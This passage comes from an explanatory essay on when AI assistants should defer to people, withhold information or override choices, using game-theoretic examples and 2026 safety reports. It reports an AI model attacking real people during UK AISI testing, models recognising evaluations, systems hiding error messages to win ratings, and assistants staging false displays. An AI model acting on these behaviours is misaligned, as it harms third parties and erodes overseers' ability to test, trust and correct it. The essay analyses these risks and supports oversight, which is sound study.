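| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits and the two can't exchange messages, the person must decide without knowing which code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the person agrees. The assistant and the person earn 1 on average.

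The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for the person's decision only when the code is modern. Legacy code then earns 3 or −1, depending on the computer's version. Modern code earns 5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the person refuses to run it. The average is 7/4, the most they can achieve without exchanging messages. If they pooled what they knew, they would run the code only when it suited the computer, and would earn an average of 2.

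The best plan without messages therefore includes actions that an informed person would have stopped. In a quarter of cases, the assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0, for a loss of 1. The pair accept this because a person who can't see the code would also refuse to run it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3.

### Why informing the person can reduce deference

As shown earlier, an agent that knows everything the other knows can decide alone. In two extreme cases, this means the pair would earn 2: if the person could also see the code, the assistant could always wait, and if the assistant could also see the version, it would never need to. The better-informed agent doesn't have to know everything relevant, as long as the other has nothing to add.

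One might expect an assistant to wait more often as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues prove that this can fail with a variant of the game. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person can see only the first digit of the version number. In the best plan, the assistant always waits, and the person allows the code only on version 2.0. They earn 1 on average.

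If the person can see the full version number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to wait only with code B, which the person allows on versions 1.1 and 2.0. They now earn 4/3. The assistant waits half as often as before, even though the person is better informed.

The person's new knowledge helps most with code B, because they can refuse on version 1.0, where the code would do the most damage, and agree on version 1.1. With code A, the same answers would block a gain of 1 and allow a loss of 2, but the person can't adjust them because they don't know which code it is. If the assistant still waited every time, the pair would earn 7/6, which is more than before but less than if the assistant handled code A itself.

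Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant can fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Its help always benefits a novice, but benefits an expert only when there are many bugs. If the assistant can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, the best plan is to wait unless there are many. If it can tell only whether there are more than a few, it should wait only when there are few. It would then fix the bugs of an expert who has some, even though this makes things worse, because waiting in that case would also mean leaving an expert with many bugs unaided.

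Limiting what an assistant knows therefore does not reliably make it defer. Garber and colleagues do not establish how often such cases occur in practice.

### Waiting as a message

When an assistant asks about some cases and not others, the person can learn something from being asked. In the earlier two-coin game, each agent sees one coin and a project is worth doing only if the two coins differ. One best plan has the assistant carry out the project if its coin shows heads and ask first if it shows tails. A person who is asked can then infer that the assistant saw tails, and so approves only if their own coin shows heads.

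A person who ignores what they could learn from the assistant's waiting would think the coins equally likely to match or differ, expect a gain, and approve the project every time. The pair would then earn ½ on average instead of ¾.

In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) studies what happens when asking also reduces the payoff. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. Asking for a decision reduces the payoff by 100.

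On the operator's estimate, the retrieval is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who infers nothing from being asked would therefore approve it, and would intervene only if they already thought a hazard more than 34% likely. The robot can predict that asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so it doesn't ask, and the load probably falls.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator stops the retrieval. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator minds accidents enough for a hazardous retrieval to mean a loss of 840, and otherwise the operator would want the item anyway. Asking about a hazard therefore gains an average of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. Since hazards occur 30% of the time, the agreement gains an average of 96 per decision. It is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator minds is above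 about 12%, however rare hazards are.

Tong also considers repeated decisions, in which an operator who doesn't react to the first request but later understands it can stop the hazardous retrievals that follow. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, always asking about hazards is still better than never asking when the chance that the operator minds is above about 13%. The operator could also learn of the hazard from a single accident, because hazardous retrievals topple the stack or drop the item 90% of the time and safe ones never do.

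An assistant can also fail to understand what a person is trying to communicate through an action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block either at the side or on top. Suppose the robot thinks there is only a 25% chance that the person wants the first shape. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that assumes they chose at random among the suitable moves raises this to 40%, so it continues with the second shape. If the person places a block on top, it becomes certain that they want the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore has no immediate way to correct the robot, even though it is trying to help and updates its beliefs correctly given its model of the person.

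A robot that treats the move as a message can do better. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to remove any doubt, so a block at the side means the first shape. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot initially believed. But someone who wanted the second shape and put the block at the side without thinking about the robot would get the wrong one. As with the warehouse operator, the gain depends on both sides interpreting the message the same way.

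### What deference costs

In the File Deletion Game, the average payoff falls from 7/4 to 1 if the assistant always waits. This loss disappears if the assistant can tell the person which code it has. The person then knows everything relevant, and the pair earn 2 even though the assistant always waits. This is an example of the earlier result from Garber and colleagues that an agent loses nothing by deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed.

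Being able to say a little more does not always bring the assistant closer to this ideal. In one of their examples, the assistant may make any of three findings, and the third can be as common as one likes. Here it occurs 98% of the time:

| Messages available to the assistant | When it waits in the best plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One, which therefore says nothing | Always | 7.50 |
| Two | After the first two findings, 2% of the time | 9.75 |
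| Three | Always | 10.25 |

When the assistant has two messages available, it uses one for each rare finding so that the person can respond correctly to both. That leaves no message for the common finding, so the assistant does better to act on that one itself. With a third message, it could report the common finding too and would not need to act on its own.

Even with full communication, an assistant can do worse by deferring if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant in the File Deletion Game reports the code accurately, but the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. With legacy code, waiting has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *e*) on version 1.0 and −*e* on version 2.0, while running the code at once yields 3 and −1. The assistant should wait if the person errs less than 25% of the time. With modern code, where a mistake could crash the computer, it should wait for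 anyone who does better than chance. If the person hears the whole report but can't work out what it implies, the effect can be the same as if the assistant couldn't send messages.

Garber and colleagues assume that asking does not reduce the payoff. If it reduces the payoff by *c* in the simple game with payoffs of +1 and −1, waiting beats acting only when *e* + *c* is below 1 − *p*. An assistant that is 95% confident would therefore do better to consult even a faultless person only if *c* is below 0.05. Their model also has only one round, so it excludes the problem of fully updated deference, which arises because an assistant can delay a decision while it learns more.

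Finally, they assume that both agents have the same prior. The patient and adviser who still disagreed after seeing the same test result had different priors. She estimates that his chance of recovery is 60% if she operates without his consent and 23% if she lets him choose the drug. She has already told him everything she knows, so better communication would not reduce this difference. To each of them, the other's prior has the same effect as an error.

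## When an assistant withholds information to help

An assistant that leaves a decision to a person can still influence that decision by controlling what the person sees. It might drop items from a list or replace a manual with a short summary. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why an assistant might do this even if it wants exactly what the person wants.

### What counts as interference

In their terms, an action interferes with a person's observations if the assistant had another action available with the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff that would have given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first, but could not produce the first from the second in the same way.

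Their main example is a person who asks a computer which versions of a program are available. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones are compatible and can remove any of the ten from the list. All of its 1,024 possible actions interfere except removing nothing.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy, its rule for deciding what to show, can still have calibrated beliefs. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of being available and, independently, a 50% chance of being compatible, and the assistant removes incompatible versions from the list of available ones. A version missing from the list then has a two-thirds chance of being unavailable and a one-third chance of being available but incompatible. A person who knows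 about the filter will assign these probabilities, but someone who thinks the list shows every available version will be certain that the missing one is unavailable, and will be wrong a third of the time.

Even if the person is unsure which policy the assistant is following, their beliefs stay calibrated as long as they start with calibrated probabilities for the possible policies. But interference may leave them more uncertain than they needed to be.

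### Passing on knowledge by removing options

In the software example, installing a version that works is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a random pick from the full list works a third of the time, while any pick from the filtered list works. If the assistant has no other way to share what it knows, every best joint plan involves removing versions. The person can take the list at face value, without realising that it contains a message.

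This does not contradict the classic theorem that more information cannot hurt someone who decides alone. Removing one version takes away information on its own, but the rule of removing exactly the incompatible versions adds some, because a person who knows the rule learns which versions are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always a best joint plan without this kind of interference. Under this second definition, an assistant can interfere by doing nothing. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked could inform the person by visibly trying to open it, which would leave the door locked anyway.

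An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person sees if the person plays their part in the best joint plan, because the person can ignore any information they don't need. In one example, the assistant installs software on a remote machine that has logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. The best assistant turns on logging first, even though this reveals its failures, because the person then runs the experiment only after a successful installation and the average rises to 0.5.

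Training an AI system on human ratings can have the opposite effect. Emmons and colleagues cite an earlier example by Lang and colleagues in which a system gets better ratings by hiding error messages. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, analyzes such failures and the incentives of an ideal assistant.

The assistant also doesn't need to filter the list if it can tell the person everything it has observed, for instance by marking the incompatible versions. But Emmons and colleagues point out that communication takes people time and effort, and that people and AI systems will sometimes misunderstand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even when an assistant can send text messages.

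### Learning what a person wants from a staged choice

An assistant may also interfere to learn something from the person. Suppose a person must choose between two computers for a job. Each relies on either graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs may come from AMD or Intel. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the person. Getting that choice right is worth 10, while the person's choice now is worth at most 1.

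Suppose both machines now on offer are CPU machines. If the assistant shows this truthfully, the person picks their preferred make and gets 1. The assistant doesn't learn whether they prefer CPUs or GPUs and has to guess later, which is worth 5 on average if both preferences are equally likely, for a total of 6. If the assistant instead makes one machine look like a GPU machine, the person's choice reveals that preference. They get their preferred make only half the time, worth 0.5 on average, but the later choice is always right and worth 10, for a total of 10.5. With these payoffs, misrepresenting the machine gives a higher total whenever the later decision is worth more than the first one.

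Unlike the filtered list, this display is false, and it counts as interference even under the definition for whole policies. It can still work on a person who knows that some displays are staged. If the display is real, the person gets what they want by trusting it. If it is staged, trusting it is no worse than choosing any other way, because each machine is equally likely to be the make they prefer.

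The two could also earn 10.5 without interference if the person used their choice as a code, taking the first machine if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because the two would have to agree beforehand to ignore the person's immediate preference. Asking the person directly would earn 11 minus any loss from answering, so it would be better than either method if that loss were less than 0.5. But if the assistant has many decisions to make, asking about each would be cumbersome.

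This incentive can exist even when the assistant has no private information, and letting the assistant send messages doesn't remove it, because the person has the information the assistant lacks. If messages can pass freely in both directions, then in at least one optimal joint plan the assistant never interferes and the person takes what they see at face value.

### Sparing an error-prone person a harder decision

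The third reason applies even if neither side has private information. For example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. Either setting could be the better one, and all four possibilities are equally likely. A full manual gives the exact values. A short summary identifies the better setting but not its value, so the person expects it to be worth 4. A person who never made mistakes would average 4 with either text.

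Emmons and colleagues use the same model of human error as the off-switch game, except that a larger β means a more reliable person. If the better setting seems worth *u* more, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*u*)).

Suppose β is 1. With the manual, the person chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of ½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 = 3.86. With the summary, the person always thinks the better setting is worth 4 and chooses correctly 98.2% of the time, for an average value of 0.982 × 4 = 3.93. The summary does better because the person makes far fewer mistakes when little is at stake and only slightly more when a lot is.

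The advantage depends on how reliable the person is:

| β | Average with the manual | Average with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (erratic) | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 (reliable) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The summary is better only when β is above about 0.77, and then by at most 0.09, whereas the manual can be better by as much as 0.34. An assistant that doesn't know how reliable the person is should therefore favor the manual.

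Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any single decision, a person who is erratic enough does at least as well with extra information, a result they find counterintuitive. But a person who is reliable enough, yet still makes some mistakes, does worse with information that reveals only how much better the best option is.

The informal explanation is that people are more likely to misread a long and complicated manual, but the calculation doesn't include length or complexity. The whole effect comes from assuming that people are careless when they can see that little is at stake, so the example is weak evidence about real manuals.

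### How much it pays to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products, running 30,000 trials to estimate the average payoff in each setting. Every product has two ratings between 0 and 1, and the payoff for choosing it is their sum. The person sees only the first rating. The assistant sees the second rating of some products and decides which products to hide. The person then chooses among the rest.

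When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the payoff. The more of the second ratings it could see, the more hiding products helped, up to a point. When it could see two of them and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the person. When the person was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what the person knew.

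The averages can be calculated exactly for a person who picks at random and for one who always picks the highest rating they can see:

| Products hidden | Random person, assistant sees 2 ratings | Reliable person, assistant sees none | Reliable person, assistant sees 2 | Reliable person, assistant sees all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
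| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Hiding products is a crude way to communicate. In the last column, the average would be 1.48 if the assistant told the person all five ratings and the person added them up correctly.

An erratic person benefits most from interference in this game but is worse off for it in the manual example. Hiding products removes bad options, while the summary leaves both options available and hides only what is at stake. An assistant therefore can't decide whether to withhold something just from knowing that a person makes mistakes.

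### When attention is limited

There is a related reason to withhold information from people when processing it takes them effort. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove in *Attention Management* that full information is guaranteed to be best only if there is a single issue to learn about. With several issues, a well-meaning adviser may do better to withhold some information so that the person concentrates on the rest. Whether a patient has the common or the rare form of an illness is a single issue, so the result gives his adviser no reason to withhold a scan.

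*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The right answer to each question is 1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for uncertain. The student can give any number from −1 to 1 and scores 4 minus the squared error. Suppose the three answers are equally likely and attention takes moderate effort (κ = 1 in the model). A student with all the material learns only enough to lean toward true or false, answers ⅔ or −⅔, and averages 3.78. If the teacher reveals only whether each statement is false, the student learns this perfectly, answers −1 or ½, and averages 3.83.

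But the student's effort also rises, from the equivalent of 0.22 points to 0.33, so the student's score minus effort falls from 3.56 to 3.50. The teacher gains from withholding only because she cares about the score and ignores the effort, so the two don't fully share a goal. If she counted effort as the student does, she could not improve on providing everything and letting the student choose what to study.

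There is some evidence that people make better decisions when an assistant withholds some information. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, used recorded decisions to train a system that shows people an AI model's prediction only when it estimates that this will reduce their errors. In a task of spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time with no predictions, 76% with all of them and 81% with selected ones. In an image task where predictions usually helped, accuracy was 77% with none, 85% with all and 86% with the best selection. In the email task, showing predictions for the cases that seemed hardest never beat showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases.

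They then ran two studies with 545 people, comparing this system with letting participants request predictions themselves. The system did better on images, with 80% accuracy against 77%, but there was no significant difference on emails. Participants followed email predictions 96% of the time when they had asked for them and 85% when the system chose to show them. Neither study included a group that saw every prediction, so the evidence that withholding beats showing everything comes from the recorded decisions. The gain over the better of the two simple policies was only one or two percentage points.

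### What changes when the person knows

A filtered list is a good summary, but it can mislead someone who doesn't know it is filtered. A person who thinks the hidden software versions are unavailable will still install a version that works today. But if they later set up another machine that needs one of the hidden versions, they may give up unnecessarily. They also can't notice if the assistant is wrong about which versions are compatible. A note saying that the list leaves out incompatible versions, with an option to show them, would solve both problems. Emmons and colleagues likewise suggest that AI systems could reveal when they interfere and let users override the interference.

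OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts concealing relevant facts and selective omission as possible forms of steering. An assistant that filters a list purely for the user's benefit has no such agenda, but a user who sees only the shortened list can't tell. One of the document's examples requires only a brief disclosure. A developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should mention that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because giving kilometres without comment counts as misleading the user.

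Disclosure is less useful when the assistant reasons much better than the person. The result about calibrated beliefs assumes that the person can work out what the assistant's policy implies. If the policy is to hide any information that would lower the expected payoff, a person who can't follow the assistant's calculations can't infer what it has hidden.

Some withholding also stops working once the other person knows about it. *The supply of information by a concerned expert* (Caplin and Leahy, 2004) considers how much to tell people whose beliefs directly affect their wellbeing. A medical adviser might want to spare her patient the fear caused by a bad finding that wouldn't change his treatment. But if he knows that she reports only good findings, he will take her silence as bad news. To spare him while he knows her policy, she would have to withhold good findings too, which would deprive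 other patients of relief.

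## When the weaker agent cannot confirm that the goal is shared

In the cases so far, both agents knew they wanted the same thing. A patient usually can't know this about his adviser. The less medicine he knows, the harder it is for him to tell honest advice from advice that serves someone else. If he turns down a good plan because he doubts her, both are worse off.

### How sure the weaker agent has to be

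Suppose a plan gains *g* if the goal is shared and loses *L* if it is not, while refusing the plan is worth 0. If the weaker agent thinks the goal is shared with probability *p*, accepting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than

*L*/(*L* + *g*).

If *g* is 10 and *L* is 90, the threshold is 90%. A patient who is 85% sure that his adviser is friendly expects the plan to be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 90 = −5, so he refuses. If she is friendly, they both miss out on 10, although neither has reasoned badly.

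A friendly adviser could still gain the 10 by acting without his permission. But an unfriendly one would also act without it, so he has good reason to resist any adviser who does this. Two agents with the same goal can then end up trying to stop each other, which is the most severe grade of conflict.

One might expect the weaker agent to accept help more readily as the stronger agent becomes able to do more. Whether that makes sense depends on how the possible loss grows:

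| Gain if the goal is shared | Threshold if the loss stays at 90 | Threshold if the loss grows in step | Threshold if the loss grows with the square of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 47% | 90% | 99% |

The threshold falls if the possible benefit grows with the stronger agent's capability but the possible harm is limited. An adviser who could already kill her patient can't do much worse by learning more medicine, but she may be able to help him more. If gains and losses grow together, the threshold stays at 90%, but the weaker agent gives up more benefit each time it refuses a friendly agent. Losses may grow faster than gains if a more powerful agent can also stop others from undoing the damage.

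### Why an honest adviser may hide the truth

Doubt about an adviser's motives can also make the advice less honest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyzes an adviser who has exactly the same preferences as the decision-maker but could be mistaken for someone biased. In his opening example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think her more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend affirmative action anyway.

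The model also fits a financial adviser. An investor is deciding what share of his savings to put into an asset that is equally likely to do well or badly. The best share equals the probability that the asset will do well. The adviser has a hint that is right 75% of the time, and she can say "buy" or "avoid". An honest adviser shares the investor's goal, while a biased one has stock to get rid of and always wants him to buy more. The investor then sees how the asset performed, revises his opinion of the adviser and consults her about a second asset. Her advice is cheap talk, as in the dosing example.

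In the second period, the adviser no longer has a reason to protect her reputation. An honest adviser reports her hint, and a biased one says "buy" whatever her hint. If the investor hears "avoid", he knows the adviser is honest and invests 25%. If he hears "buy", he invests 67% if he is 80% sure that she is honest, but only 58% if he is 50% sure. An honest adviser can therefore help him more if he trusts her, which gives her a reason to care about her reputation in the first period.

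Suppose he starts out 80% sure that she is honest, and that in the first period, too, an honest adviser would tell the truth and a biased one would always say "buy". If she says "avoid", he becomes certain that she is honest. If she says "buy", his trust falls to 50% when the asset does badly and to 75% when it does well. It falls even when she is right because biased advisers say "buy" more often than honest ones.

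An honest adviser with a favourable hint must therefore choose between helping the decision-maker now and keeping his trust for later. With these numbers, and assuming a biased adviser would care equally about both decisions, the honest adviser tells the truth unless the second decision matters about 34 times as much as the first. If the decision-maker starts out only 50% sure that she is honest, she stops telling the truth when the second decision matters 12 times as much.

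Beyond that point, honest advisers start to say "avoid" when they believe "buy", which gives both honest and biased advisers more reason to say "avoid". The word now carries less information, so saying it falsely does less harm to the current decision. "Buy" looks more suspicious, so even a biased adviser gains less by saying it. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough, the honest adviser's eagerness to distinguish herself from a biased one makes the first-period advice convey nothing. She therefore cannot distinguish herself, and the investor puts in half his savings whatever he hears.

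This total loss of information occurs only when the first decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. Reputation also has benefits, since a biased adviser may sometimes tell the truth to seem honest, and the investor may learn whom to trust. Morris finds that the investor can end up better or worse off than if he never revised his opinion of the adviser.

Greater accuracy can make an adviser less tempted to lie. If her hints are right 95% of the time in both periods, the second decision has to matter about 50 times as much as the first before she lies, compared with 34 times when her hints were less accurate. The threshold is higher because her honest report does more good and, if the asset does well as she expects, the investor's trust in her falls only from 80% to 79%.

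But the result depends on the adviser being unable to prove what she saw. If she could show the investor the evidence afterwards, concern for her reputation would keep her honest. A wide gap in reasoning makes such proof harder, since the investor may not understand the evidence. An honest adviser could also speak freely if the investor thought she was equally likely to be biased for or against the asset, because neither "buy" nor "avoid" would then look suspicious.

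### What could show that the goal is shared

The adviser can't solve the problem by assuring the patient that she wants only his recovery, because an unfriendly adviser would say the same. If both kinds of adviser would always give this assurance, a patient who was 85% sure beforehand that his adviser was friendly is still 85% sure afterwards. To get past 90%, he needs evidence that a friendly adviser is at least 1.6 times as likely to produce as an unfriendly one.

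An AI system's correct answer about harm can be a poor guide to what it will do. While the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The attacks don't prove that it wanted to hurt anyone, because it also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

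A sacrifice can be more convincing than a promise, but only if a friendly agent is more willing to make it than an unfriendly one. Suppose the patient's permission is worth 10 to a friendly adviser and 50 to an unfriendly one. Giving up 9 to win his trust would not show that an adviser is friendly, because an unfriendly one would do it even more gladly. The sacrifice has to hurt an unfriendly agent more. For example, if the investor let his adviser choose the investment, an honest adviser could buy so little of the asset that a biased one would not copy her. But because the honest adviser shares the investor's goal, buying too little would hurt them both.

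People can also disagree about what a sacrifice reveals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a dispute about whether Anthropic's conduct shows a commitment to safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed decisions that had hurt the company commercially, such as supporting AI regulation and strict safeguards against biological weapons, but noted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions hurt the company, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled it to make several of them.

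A record of good behaviour in cases that people can check is useful evidence if an unfriendly agent would sometimes fail. Suppose a friendly agent passes every test, while an unfriendly one fails a tenth of the tests it doesn't recognize. If the unfriendly agent would recognize none of the tests, five passes raise confidence that an agent is friendly from 85% to more than 90%. The same increase takes 116 passes if the unfriendly agent would recognize 96% of the tests and behave well in all of those.

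The 96% figure comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It is the share of test cases in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without recognizing that it is being tested, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. The calculation therefore shows only how much of its value a record could lose.

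Some evidence suggests that this suspicion affects what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity during Anthropic's behavioural tests. In 43% of transcripts, the analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a related doubt, that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

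### Inspection by outsiders

Outside inspectors can examine a model's training and safeguards as well as its behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It draws on the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

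METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report.

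They thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Under the acceptance rule, limited capabilities are a reason to think *L* is small, not that *p* is high. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, unless evidence about their goals also improves.

Even a thorough inspection may leave the public with little evidence to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access, and METR could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust the inspectors' judgment. That may still be easier than trusting the AI system directly, because readers can compare several inspectors and are closer to them in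 ability.

### Accepting correction despite good values

If people can't yet tell whether an AI system shares their goals, they may refuse its plans even when it does, and the system has to decide how to respond. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution it uses in training Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. Anthropic introduced the current version in *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

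Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems during the current stage of AI development, even when Claude is confident that it knows better. Claude might be right and have good evidence, but people don't have that evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude based on the evidence they do have. Training is also imperfect, so Claude could have flawed values without realising it. Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, told Valentine (2026) in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that models need to be very responsive to human oversight "right now".

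Accepting correction can also benefit a friendly system by making people more willing to use it. Suppose a plan does 10 units of good if the system is friendly and 90 units of harm if it isn't. If people can stop a harmful plan partway and limit the harm to 30 units, the confidence they need to accept the plan falls from 90% to 75%. People who are 85% sure the system is friendly now accept the plan, which is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 units on average, instead of rejecting it and getting nothing.

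A system's willingness to accept correction protects people only if it doesn't depend on the system's other values being good. If a system with bad values resisted whenever it thought people were wrong, the possible loss would still be 90. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot waits because it expects the person's answer to improve the decision.

The main objection to deferring is that it gives up real benefits when the AI is right. Suppose 100 systems each propose such a plan, nobody can stop the plans partway, and 85 of the systems are friendly. If people refuse every plan and all the systems accept, people lose 850 in benefits and avoid 1,350 in harm. Deferring does more good than harm overall, but an override would have been better in the 85 friendly cases. If 95 were friendly and people still refused every plan, they would lose 950 in benefits to avoid 450 in harm. Deferring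 therefore becomes harder to justify if people remain suspicious after the evidence has improved. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that the losses may not be small, and accepts them.

A badly trained AI system could be as sincerely convinced that its values are good as a friendly one. If both are equally likely to feel sure, the feeling isn't evidence of good values, even to the system itself. A system has a stronger case for acting without confirmation when its advantage is in knowledge of the world. If an AI has correctly worked out that a treatment will save lives but can't explain its reasoning, waiting can still lead to deaths that the treatment would have prevented.

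Anthropic allows Claude to disagree openly and to refuse to take part in what it considers wrong. But an AI that argues against a safeguard faces the same problem as Morris's honest adviser, because an unfriendly AI would make the same argument. An AI that wants people to trust it later therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even about a safeguard that does more harm than good. Morris notes that an adviser who also values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to speak honestly, since she loses something by lying even when nobody believes her.

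## Whether knowing better justifies overriding someone's choice

Suppose the patient knows that the adviser wants only his recovery. She is right about treatments far more often than he is, but he still refuses the operation she recommends. Whether she may operate anyway is a question about paternalism, and philosophers disagree about whether, and how much, her greater reliability matters.

### Kinds of paternalism

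The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for treating someone paternalistically: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without his consent, and only because she believes it will make him better off or promote his interests or values. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are a standard example. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient only to help him recover also meets all three conditions. If she operates only to earn the fee, she is not being paternalistic, even if he recovers.

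Soft paternalism, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended in 1986, allows interfering with a choice only if it is not voluntary, or to find out whether it is. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, and let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

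Another distinction concerns what the interference corrects. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* lists several names for this distinction, including "means paternalism" and "ends paternalism" from Le Grand and New (2015). A means paternalist makes people who care more about safety than convenience wear seat belts, while an ends paternalist makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair to the extra safety.

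A shared goal rules out ends paternalism, which is imposing different ends on someone, because an adviser who ranks all outcomes as her patient does has no different ends to impose. She could still override his choice of how to reach the goal, which is means paternalism, because two people who both want a recovery can disagree about whether to operate.

Soft paternalism might seem able to settle such disagreements. On Feinberg's account, a choice is fully voluntary only if the person wasn't coerced, knew the relevant facts, was calm, reasoned correctly and thought it over. Few choices meet all these conditions, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. If the patient refuses because he hasn't heard about the scan, a soft paternalist may delay him until the adviser has told him.

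Suppose the patient has heard about the scan and still refuses. He is reasoning badly by the adviser's standards, so she could call his choice involuntary. The better she reasons, the more of his choices fall short of her standards, until she could use any disagreement as a reason to override him. Begon describes a related danger, that people's existing mistrust of certain groups may influence where they set the threshold for a voluntary choice. Soft paternalism protects the patient from a much abler adviser only if ordinary people usually meet that threshold.

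### Whether people know their own case best

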